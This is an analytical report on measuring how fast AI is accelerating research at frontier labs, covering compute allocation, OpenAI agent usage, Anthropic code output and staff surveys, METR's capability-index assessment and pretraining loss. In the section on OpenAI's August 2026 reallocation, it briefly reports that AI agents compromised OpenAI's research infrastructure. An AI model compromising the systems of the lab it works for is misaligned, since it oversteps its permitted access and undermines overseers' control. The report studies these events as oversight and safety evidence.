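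Only about a tenth of the $5 billion went to final training runs for released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, also estimated that final runs took about 23% of research computing at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that had just listed their shares. The rest of a developer's research computing goes to work such as running experiments, generating data and training models that it never releases.

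The size of a final training run is therefore a poor guide to how much research a lab does. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less computing power than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's spending on research computing was growing from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

Epoch AI also has 2025 figures for MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic. The Anthropic figures are reported company projections from late that year. The table treats the two kinds of spending as the whole computing bill.

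| Company and period | Research computing | Inference | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Z.ai has by far the highest research share, but it had revenue of only $27 million in those six months, so it had few customers to serve. Its high share is therefore not evidence that AI had automated its research.

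The same figures give a rough lower limit for the capital share. Anthropic spent about $2.9 billion in 2025 on everything except computing, including staff. Even if all of that went to research, computing made up 59% of research spending, and if only half did, the share was 74%. This range is too wide for us to detect a moderate change from one year to the next.

Newer information comes from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that the company spent that amount in the first half of 2026, when revenue was $16.3 billion. Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that most of the computing went to research and development and an estimated less than a third served customers. So serving customers cost less than about $3 billion.

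Epoch AI's figures put customers' share of Anthropic's computing at about 40% in 2025. A fall to less than a third while sales were growing so quickly might mean that the company's own agents were using more computing. But larger training runs, or serving customers with less computing, would also lower the share, and the two figures may not use the same definitions. Dividing computing only between research and customers also doesn't show how much goes to internal inference, and a planned check of how Anthropic divides its computing did not go ahead.

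### OpenAI's reallocation in August 2026

OpenAI has published a more detailed record of how it moved computing power between models during a few weeks in the summer of 2026. On 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with significant new restrictions. The amount of reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted, and OpenAI paused it for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

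On 7 August, OpenAI added restrictions specific to Astra, its newest model, because of early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Researchers had to run it in more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

OpenAI gives only percentages, but they are enough to work out the relative sizes. If Astra-class models started with 100 units, they lost 59.2. Other models gained 85% of that, or about 50 units. This was a 17.2% rise, so the other models must have started with about 293.

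| | Before 7 August | A week later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 100 | 41 | −59% |
| Other models | 293 | 343 | +17% |
| Total | 393 | 384 | −2% |

The total computing power used for this work fell by about 2%, while the amount used on Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, fell by more than half. A reader needs both figures to see how far the restrictions reduced work on Astra and how little the total changed. OpenAI says the pattern is consistent with researchers moving some of their training and experiments to other models, and that researchers also described finding other uses for the chips.

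The purpose of the computing also changed. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing for Astra-class experiments went to testing safety and security improvements. In a chart of computing by model, this testing would look the same as work to make Astra more capable.

The figures cover only the reinforcement learning jobs that OpenAI analysed, so computing power may also have moved to or from other parts of the lab. A nearly constant total also does not mean that research continued at nearly the same pace, because an experiment on an older model may be less useful than one on the newest.

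A lab could shift internal inference between models in the same way. If a regulator tracked only the agents running on the lab's newest model, the lab could move the work to an older one, and the recorded figure would fall even if AI did as much of the research as before.

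## What do records of AI use by a lab's own staff show?

Computing records can show that a lab's agents are busier, but they show little about what the agents do or whether it helps. Labs have more informative records, such as how long agents run, which tasks researchers give them and how much code they write. Labs also ask their staff how much faster they work with AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both published data of this kind in 2026.

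Nearly all of these data measure activity, which can multiply without a matching rise in progress. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, with five spent writing code and five spent waiting for training runs, reading results and deciding what to try next. If AI makes the coding eight times faster and nothing else changes, the project takes about 5.6 weeks, so the researcher finishes projects 1.8 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the researcher would finish projects only twice as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic says it has already run into this limit, because human review became a bottleneck once staff began to produce much more code.

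### How much OpenAI's researchers use agents

OpenAI's account, published on 6 September 2026, counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The figures cover most but not all of this group's use of coding agents, because the tools change so quickly.

At the start of the year, the median researcher used agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at OpenAI's API prices, and the 90th percentile was more than $7,000. Over a year of 250 working days, that would come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million, respectively. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower.

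Most of the increase in median spending came late. Willison (2026) describes OpenAI's chart as showing almost nothing in February, about $150 a day in June and roughly $600 by late August, with a steep climb from late July. He guesses that staff got the model later released as GPT-6 Astra around then. That is plausible, although spending kept climbing after 7 August, when OpenAI restricted where its researchers could run Astra. If he is right, part of the jump may also reflect price, because a model that costs twice as much per token doubles spending even if researchers give it no more work.

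OpenAI's most quoted figure is that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the human staff's working time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the August figure to 24.8 agent-hours per human workday, based on an eight-hour day. The total includes time from agents started by other agents, and many agents run at the same time.

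An average like this could come from a few heavy users. In a group of 100 researchers, five people who each ran 20 agents around the clock would supply 300 agent-workdays a day, or 3 per researcher, even if the other 95 ran none. The median of $600 rules out a split that extreme at OpenAI. A more serious problem is that running time doesn't measure work done. An agent that runs for eight hours and makes no progress counts the same as one that fixes eight bugs in that time. And if a new model did every task in half the time, the figure would fall from 3.1 to about 1.6 with no loss of output.

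The number is also useful for selling AI, and OpenAI repeated it in an essay about how more capable models let customers afford more work. This is reason to be a little wary of which figures a company chooses to publish, although OpenAI's research account is fairly open about the figures' weaknesses.

The researchers also run more experiments. The number per active experimenter peaked in August 2026, in records going back to January 2025. It rose along with the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but the company notes that its computing power also grew significantly over the same period. Researchers with more chips would probably run more experiments even without agents.

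OpenAI's researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and the company doesn't know of another human-run channel that receives those requests instead. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues fix their experiments report falling attendance, and one has stopped holding them. This evidence is harder to inflate because it concerns what people stopped doing. Agents seem to be answering questions that colleagues used to answer, which saves time but is a modest gain compared with discovering a better way to train models.

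OpenAI says these findings are consistent with its staff's impression that agents are meaningfully speeding up research, but that overall progress probably won't keep pace with the individual figures. As agents take over some tasks, the ones that are hardest to automate take up more of the researchers' effort and limit overall progress, and computing power may become a tighter limit too. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and notes that the easiest to collect, such as the amount of code, have an uncertain relationship to research progress.

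### What the agents work on

A raw token count does not distinguish routine code from research planning. OpenAI therefore sorted its agents' output into the six phases of Epoch AI's task list, a use Epoch AI had suggested. Epoch AI worries that forecasters will otherwise extrapolate whatever is easy to measure.

Epoch AI divided the phases further. "Run", for example, covers watching training runs, keeping the hardware healthy and keeping finished models available to users. It split a task whenever AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times. It made finer distinctions for tasks that need research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree most about when AI will be able to do those.

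Sorting OpenAI's tokens by type of work shows that the mix changed as use grew. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January. By August it had grown, but technical help and the monitoring of runs had also increased notably. A total token count could not have distinguished this change from an increase in coding alone.

The minimal share of tokens spent on high-level planning fits the other evidence that people make most of the decisions, but token counts are a poor measure of who decides. An agent might write 200,000 tokens of code for an experiment and only 500 to recommend that the lab drop the project. Even if agents made every such decision, planning would be only about 0.25% of the total, so a small share doesn't by itself show that people are still in charge. Counting how many decisions agents propose and how often researchers accept them would be more informative.

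### How often the agents succeed

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need to do them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but humans intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

An intervention may be brief, and a researcher who spends ten minutes correcting an agent on a six-hour task still saves a lot of time. But someone has to notice the mistake, so these tasks are not evidence that agents could run overnight unsupervised.

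Anthropic publishes a similar measure with a stricter definition. It counts a session as successful only if another Claude judges that Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

Comparing OpenAI's success rates with Anthropic's would be a mistake, because the rate depends considerably on how success is defined. Suppose agents complete 70 tasks out of 100, and a researcher has to correct the agent in 40 of those 70. The success rate is 70% if corrected tasks count and 30% if they don't.

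The mix of tasks also changes. Researchers may give harder problems to a better model, which lowers the success rate, or learn to avoid tasks that agents do badly, which raises it. OpenAI's figures include only tasks whose outcome its classifier could determine. These are probably easier to check than most research, so the success rates may be too high for research as a whole.

### Eight times more code at Anthropic

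According to Anthropic, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per person had been flat from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for lines of code, and that the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but presumably worth less than four years of an engineer's time, since Anthropic had not assigned anyone to make them.

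Anthropic's staff don't entirely agree about the quality of Claude's code, but many think it was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good.

### How much research is that worth?

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate how much more research value each Anthropic researcher produces, given the eightfold increase in code. This is his own view, and he notes that others at METR disagree. His simplest model treats research as a combination of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and running experiments:

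U = M^β

Here M is the increase in code, β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and U is the resulting increase in research output per person. If researchers spent half their time coding and AI doesn't help with anything else, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

This model sets the elasticity of substitution between code and other work at one. The true value could be lower, in which case a researcher with plenty of code still has to wait for ideas and results, or higher, in which case more code makes up for less of other work. Kwa therefore repeated the calculation with other elasticities.

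| Elasticity | Coding speed-up per hour that would produce 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Research output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

The answer hardly changes with the assumed elasticity, because the amount of code people write depends on how fast they can write it and how much they want. At a low elasticity, researchers soon have enough code and move on to other work, so they could only have reached eight times the output if coding had become enormously faster, which would free up most of their coding time. At a high elasticity, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same increase. The agreement is partly luck, since it is closest when output rises about 7.4 times and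 would be weaker for a much larger or smaller increase.

The result depends heavily on assuming that researchers write extra code only when it is the best use of their time. If other work were a strict bottleneck, and coding had taken half of their time, useful code could at most double. Kwa concludes from the eightfold increase that the bottleneck cannot be that strict, but the increase could equally mean that much of the new code does little for research.

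Kwa takes this possibility seriously. In an earlier METR trial, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines of code when they could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.83. Researchers may also write code because it has become fun, or build tools they barely need, such as one at METR that draws a diagram of all the tasks in a project. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and that about half of it might have very little value.

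The table applies Kwa's simple formula to these adjustments. It also varies the share of time spent coding, which Kwa holds at one half but considers quite uncertain.

| Increase in useful code | 30% of time on coding | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times, at face value | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 4.4 times, after adjusting for length | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 2.7 times, on Rush's assumptions | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

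So the same eightfold increase could mean that research output per person rose by 30% or that it more than quadrupled. The elasticity matters much less than the quality of the code and the share of time spent writing it, both of which Anthropic could measure.

Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5 times, partly because he also considers a model in which AI speeds up routine code more than important code. He doubts that longer code explains most of the increase, because AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, and output then rose to 5.8 times and 8 times over the next two quarters. This argument is reasonable, but he admits that code could become more bloated when people no longer have time to read it. His estimate could also be too low, since he assumes AI helps only with code. If AI made other work 1.3 times as productive, the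 2.83 would become 3.22.

### From faster researchers to a faster lab

Computing power limits how much a lab gains from faster researchers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from an AI safety organisation, proposes a rough formula:

speed of AI research = (researchers' speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in computing for experiments)^0.45

If computing power stays the same, researchers who work 2.83 times as fast speed up research by a factor of about 1.77. Redwood Research also guesses that two thirds of AI progress comes from research and the rest from larger training runs. Overall progress would then be about 1.5 times as fast (2/3 × 1.77 + 1/3).

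The exponents are guesses. Redwood Research considers both 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for the researchers' exponent, which would give an overall factor from 1.2 to 1.7.

The choice of formula also matters for Anthropic's safety rules, which treat it as a warning sign if AI doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic estimated in April that this doubling would require roughly ten times the fourfold productivity gain its staff reported. Redwood Research thinks a gain of about 5.3 times would be enough. If Redwood is right, a fourfold gain would be most of the way to that threshold, so it matters a great deal whether the staff's estimate was accurate.

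### What Anthropic asked its staff

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. They said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it made them 50% more productive. They also said 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. Anthropic also reported that completed code changes per engineer rose by 67% when it adopted its coding agent, Claude Code. That increase roughly fits the self-reports, but it is another measure of activity.

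Anthropic's staff surveys became more important once Claude could pass most of the company's automated tests of research ability. In early 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, considers this weak evidence because the lowest answer staff could choose was a chance of less than 50%. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, the result would have looked the same as if they had all thought it impossible. METR wanted an option for less than 1%, or a question that accepted any percentage.

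The wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Staff were told at the start of the survey that it would help rule a higher risk level in or out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". Five people still gave a less reassuring answer at first, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. METR found no sign of strong pressure, though it saw only summaries of these exchanges. But a company that queries only the worrying answers will miss any reassuring answers that are mistaken.

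One of the five never directly answered the question as Anthropic meant it. METR pointed out that Anthropic's summary had counted this missing answer as a no.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of automated research. Evidence from public use isn't available for a model that only a lab's staff can use. METR also objected that even if full automation is ruled out, AI could still greatly accelerate research, for example by carrying out all of it while people chose its direction.

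Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic didn't follow up this time, but suspected the numbers would have fallen if it had.

The fourfold productivity gain came from a separate poll of 130 research staff in March 2026. They compared their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Redwood Research estimated the gain at about 1.55 times, with low confidence, and complained in April that Anthropic had published almost nothing about how it ran the poll.

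In the first weeks, staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. When Anthropic checked, each contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a method that a person had specified. Anthropic checked only these claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody noticed.

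Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August, Anthropic said AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

### Speed and value in METR's own survey

METR tried to design better questions. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked them separately about speed (how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more valuable their work had become).

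A reported speed-up can overstate the value AI adds when it includes tasks that people do only because AI makes them quick. Suppose a researcher spends 10% of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and AI doesn't speed up the rest of their work. Doing the same work without AI would take 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks. The researcher could truthfully report a speed-up of 3.9 times, but the extra value is one website that nobody had thought worth building before.

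METR found a median speed-up of 3 times, but median gains in value of only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. It guesses that staff who answer Anthropic's surveys may be thinking of how much faster they do their current tasks, which would make their estimates too high. Anthropic tried to avoid this in its March question by specifying projects that people would have worked on anyway, but respondents may not have followed the distinction closely.

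The 349 respondents were not a representative sample of technical workers, let alone of frontier lab staff. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and it recruited others through its own contacts. METR's own employees, who know its earlier research on exaggerated self-reports, gave lower estimates of value than any other group. METR also examined seven people who reported at least tenfold gains on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

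The best evidence that developers exaggerate how much AI speeds them up comes from a trial in early 2025, in which METR randomly assigned whether experienced developers could use AI for each task. They thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Today's agents are far better, so a lab can't correct its staff's estimates by subtracting 40 percentage points. Repeating the trial would show how large the error is now, but by 2026 many developers were no longer willing to work without AI, and METR could not repeat it properly.

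## Can outsiders measure the pace of progress inside a lab?

Staff surveys and code counts measure how much AI seems to help researchers, so they are only indirect evidence of a lab's progress. Testing each new model shows more directly whether models are improving faster than they used to. Anyone can test models that are on sale, but outsiders need the lab's cooperation to test unreleased ones. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic gave METR what METR called unprecedented access to its data.

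A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

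*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR therefore did not test the models itself, and its assessment is an independent analysis of Anthropic's own measurements.

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. These tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can check. METR said it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

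### How the capability index works

A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because models soon get nearly everything right. Epoch AI's capability index gets around this by combining many benchmarks. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale, and assumes that the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where s measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Statisticians choose the values of C, D and s that best fit all the known results. They can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both.

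Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, called AECI. According to 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese trade report with a somewhat sensational tone, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since. METR estimates that progress sped up by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which would mean that Anthropic made about two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year.

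The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

The assumption matters because index points have no natural unit. Suppose a lab's best model goes from 150 to 160 in one year and to 180 in the next, so the yearly gain doubles from 10 points to 20. If the hardest tasks are closer together in difficulty than the formula implies, the same test results might put the last model at 172, and the yearly gain would have grown by only 20%.

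| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 (earlier pace = 1) |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The earlier scores of Anthropic's models may have been too low, or the models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. METR's overall judgement is higher than most of the alternatives because it also relied on evidence it could not publish.

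Anthropic's newest unreleased model, which METR calls Model 4, scored above 50% on all 15 benchmarks it took. Under the index's formula, this means the model's capability now exceeds the difficulty of every benchmark. The index is less precise at high scores, because a rise from 97% to 98% implies about as large a gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 60%. A few badly written questions can therefore noticeably shift a model's index score. METR found problems with three of the 15 benchmarks, and leaving them out raised Model 4's index score by 1.1 points, or about two weeks of progress at the current rate. This error is small, but such errors will grow as models approach full marks. Kinniment and colleagues report the same problem with public models.

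### What the unreleased models add

METR's data include scores for models never released to the public, so they provide the most direct test so far of what release-based data miss. METR dated each of these models to when most of Anthropic's employees could use it, which puts it on the same timeline as the released models.

Model 4, which Anthropic finished training in September or October, scored 178.6, compared with 174.5 for Claude Opus 5.5, a public model. The 4.1-point gap is about seven weeks of progress at the current rate, or a little over three months at the old one. An outsider who knew only the public models would therefore have somewhat underestimated Anthropic's capability.

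The unreleased models matter more for identifying what kind of change took place. In August, Anthropic had suggested that the rise in its scores might be a one-time jump due to new tools and evaluation methods. The table compares a hypothetical 10-point jump, followed by progress at the old rate of 15 points a year, with a lasting increase in the rate to 30 points a year.

| Months since the change | Points gained after a one-time jump | Points gained with a lasting speed-up |
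|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 15 | 10 |
| 8 | 20 | 20 |
| 12 | 25 | 30 |
| 16 | 30 | 40 |

The two lines cross after eight months, so both explanations fit a model finished at that point. Later models can be used to test which explanation is right, but they are the ones a lab is least likely to have released.

METR ran a similar test. It fitted both explanations, a lasting speed-up and a one-time jump, to the scores of Claude Mythos 5 and earlier models, then used them to predict the scores of four later models, three of them unreleased. The predictions were off by an average of 1.9 points assuming a lasting speed-up and 3.9 assuming a one-time jump. When METR repeated the comparison on resampled data, the lasting speed-up gave the more accurate predictions 81% of the time. This is decent evidence, though it comes from only four models.

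In *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a combination of a large jump with the Mythos models and faster progress afterwards, at 1.63 times the old rate, also fits quite well. METR's test counts against a jump with no change of pace afterwards, but not against this combination. dprkay also noticed that two of the unreleased entries share dates with public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points. These entries may be versions of the same underlying models as the public ones, in which case they add less new information than two separate models would.

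Adding the unreleased models strengthened the case for a lasting speed-up much more than it changed the estimate of its size. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares METR's estimate of 1.9 with one of about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card, and both are well inside METR's interval. Mowshowitz thinks that someone with only the public models could reasonably have argued that there was a jump at Mythos and the pace was otherwise unchanged, but that the internal models rule this out.

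### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration, because Anthropic's has grown more slowly since October 2025 than before. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and attributes the rest to more researchers and more computing power for inference. If the pace has doubled, it would have risen to roughly 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help.

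The 80% figure is a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to code, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although staff described early signs of such contributions.

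The timing makes it harder to attribute the speed-up mainly to AI. The index starts rising faster in October 2025, when Anthropic's models were much weaker than they are now, and METR agrees that other factors probably played a large part at first. If progress has been steady at the new rate since then, AI's contribution must have grown about as fast as the other factors faded. That is possible, but it seems at least as likely that the pace rose gradually and that there are too few models to show it.

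nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running thread of notes, offers a rival explanation in a comment on METR's assessment. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which large-scale reinforcement learning trains to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that speed-up, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models had no such speed-up in 2024 but had one of about the same size in late 2025, which is visible even in public data. Perhaps the same training method simply reached Anthropic a year later.

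Catching up on training methods is a serious alternative explanation, because it explains why each lab sped up once and why the whole frontier did not speed up twice. If Anthropic has only caught up, its progress should continue at the new rate or slow down as the method matures, whereas progress should keep speeding up as the models improve if AI is doing more and more of the research.

Another objection concerns computing used for research rather than for final training runs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing for experiments. Counting this additional computing reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

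Tadepalli uses the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's formula for the speed of research, which gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and computing an exponent of 0.45. If AI and hiring together triple a lab's research labour, and its research computing also triples, research goes three times as fast. On a log scale, labour accounts for 55% of that increase and computing for 45%. Some of the extra labour comes from new staff, so AI's share is below 55% and could easily be below half.

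Whether this contradicts METR depends on what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI made it worth having, AI indirectly caused that part of the speed-up too. But a lab that could not get the chips would have sped up much less.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling driven by more research labour rules out the strongest version of the view that a shortage of computing power would hold back automated research, but thinks the shortage could still matter later. If research computing grew along with labour, as Tadepalli supposes, the doubling is weaker evidence against such a bottleneck than Davidson thinks.

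### What Anthropic said in August

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. METR read the private version as part of its assessment, and Brinsa describes how the two versions differ. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed 2.

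METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because nobody can measure the pace of AI research well enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and a reader of the public version could reasonably have thought the factor was 1.3.

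The number 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and if the increase is plausibly due to AI automating that research rather than to more computing or other inputs.

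METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the main assessment, agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but said it was plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, concluded from the published version that Anthropic had already met it.

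The choice of baseline could change how large the speedup appears. METR compares the current pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025, and acknowledges that this may have been an unusually slow period for Anthropic. If the company had once sustained 20 points a year before AI contributed much, the current pace of 29 points a year would be only 1.45 times that rate.

### What METR could not publish

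Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't check this conclusion because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

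Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is plausible, since competitors would want details of how a lab makes progress. METR could tell readers where a redaction affected its conclusions, but said they still have to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

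The full evidence might not have settled the matter either. METR says that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are very uncertain how to combine it.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. It did so midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion on this point. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without this conflict review that person's work. It also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. An evaluator that depends on a lab's goodwill is less independent than one with a right to the data, though none of this shows that METR's conclusions are wrong.

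### Pretraining loss as a second measure

Labs have another measure of progress that does not involve benchmarks. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen:

loss = −(1/N) × sum over N tokens of ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 50%, the loss is about 0.69. If it gives them 60%, the loss is about 0.51. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so loss is also called log-perplexity. A loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

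Loss does not depend on anyone's choice of test questions, and it has remained useful while many benchmarks became too easy. But outsiders can't normally calculate it for a frontier model, because they would need the version from before the later stages of training.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of 13 OpenAI models trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of the company's own code that the models had not seen in training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The fit leaves out OpenAI's newest internal model, although OpenAI had published its loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*,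 notes that that model was clearly ahead of GPT-6.2.

The factor of seven depends on how one draws the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten. The factor does not mean that OpenAI's research became seven times as fast, since loss is only one effect of research and the earlier rate was very low. OpenAI's models improved little on this measure in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although they became far more useful.

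Most of that improvement came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and hardly affects loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and OpenAI's early reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, also points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A lab could therefore fully automate its reinforcement learning work, and its models could improve much faster, without changing the trend in its pretraining loss.

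### Why OpenAI's loss may have fallen faster

AI might have helped OpenAI's researchers find better ways to pretrain models, but there is a more ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then caught up by fixing its problems, applying two years of ordinary human research, and using computing power it had not been able to use well before. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

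If so, the average over the whole record is more informative than the rate since February. If the faster rate lasted about half a year, loss fell by roughly 0.15 over three and three quarter years, or 0.04 a year, which is less than twice the rate before the break. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but calls it the null hypothesis that other explanations have to improve on.

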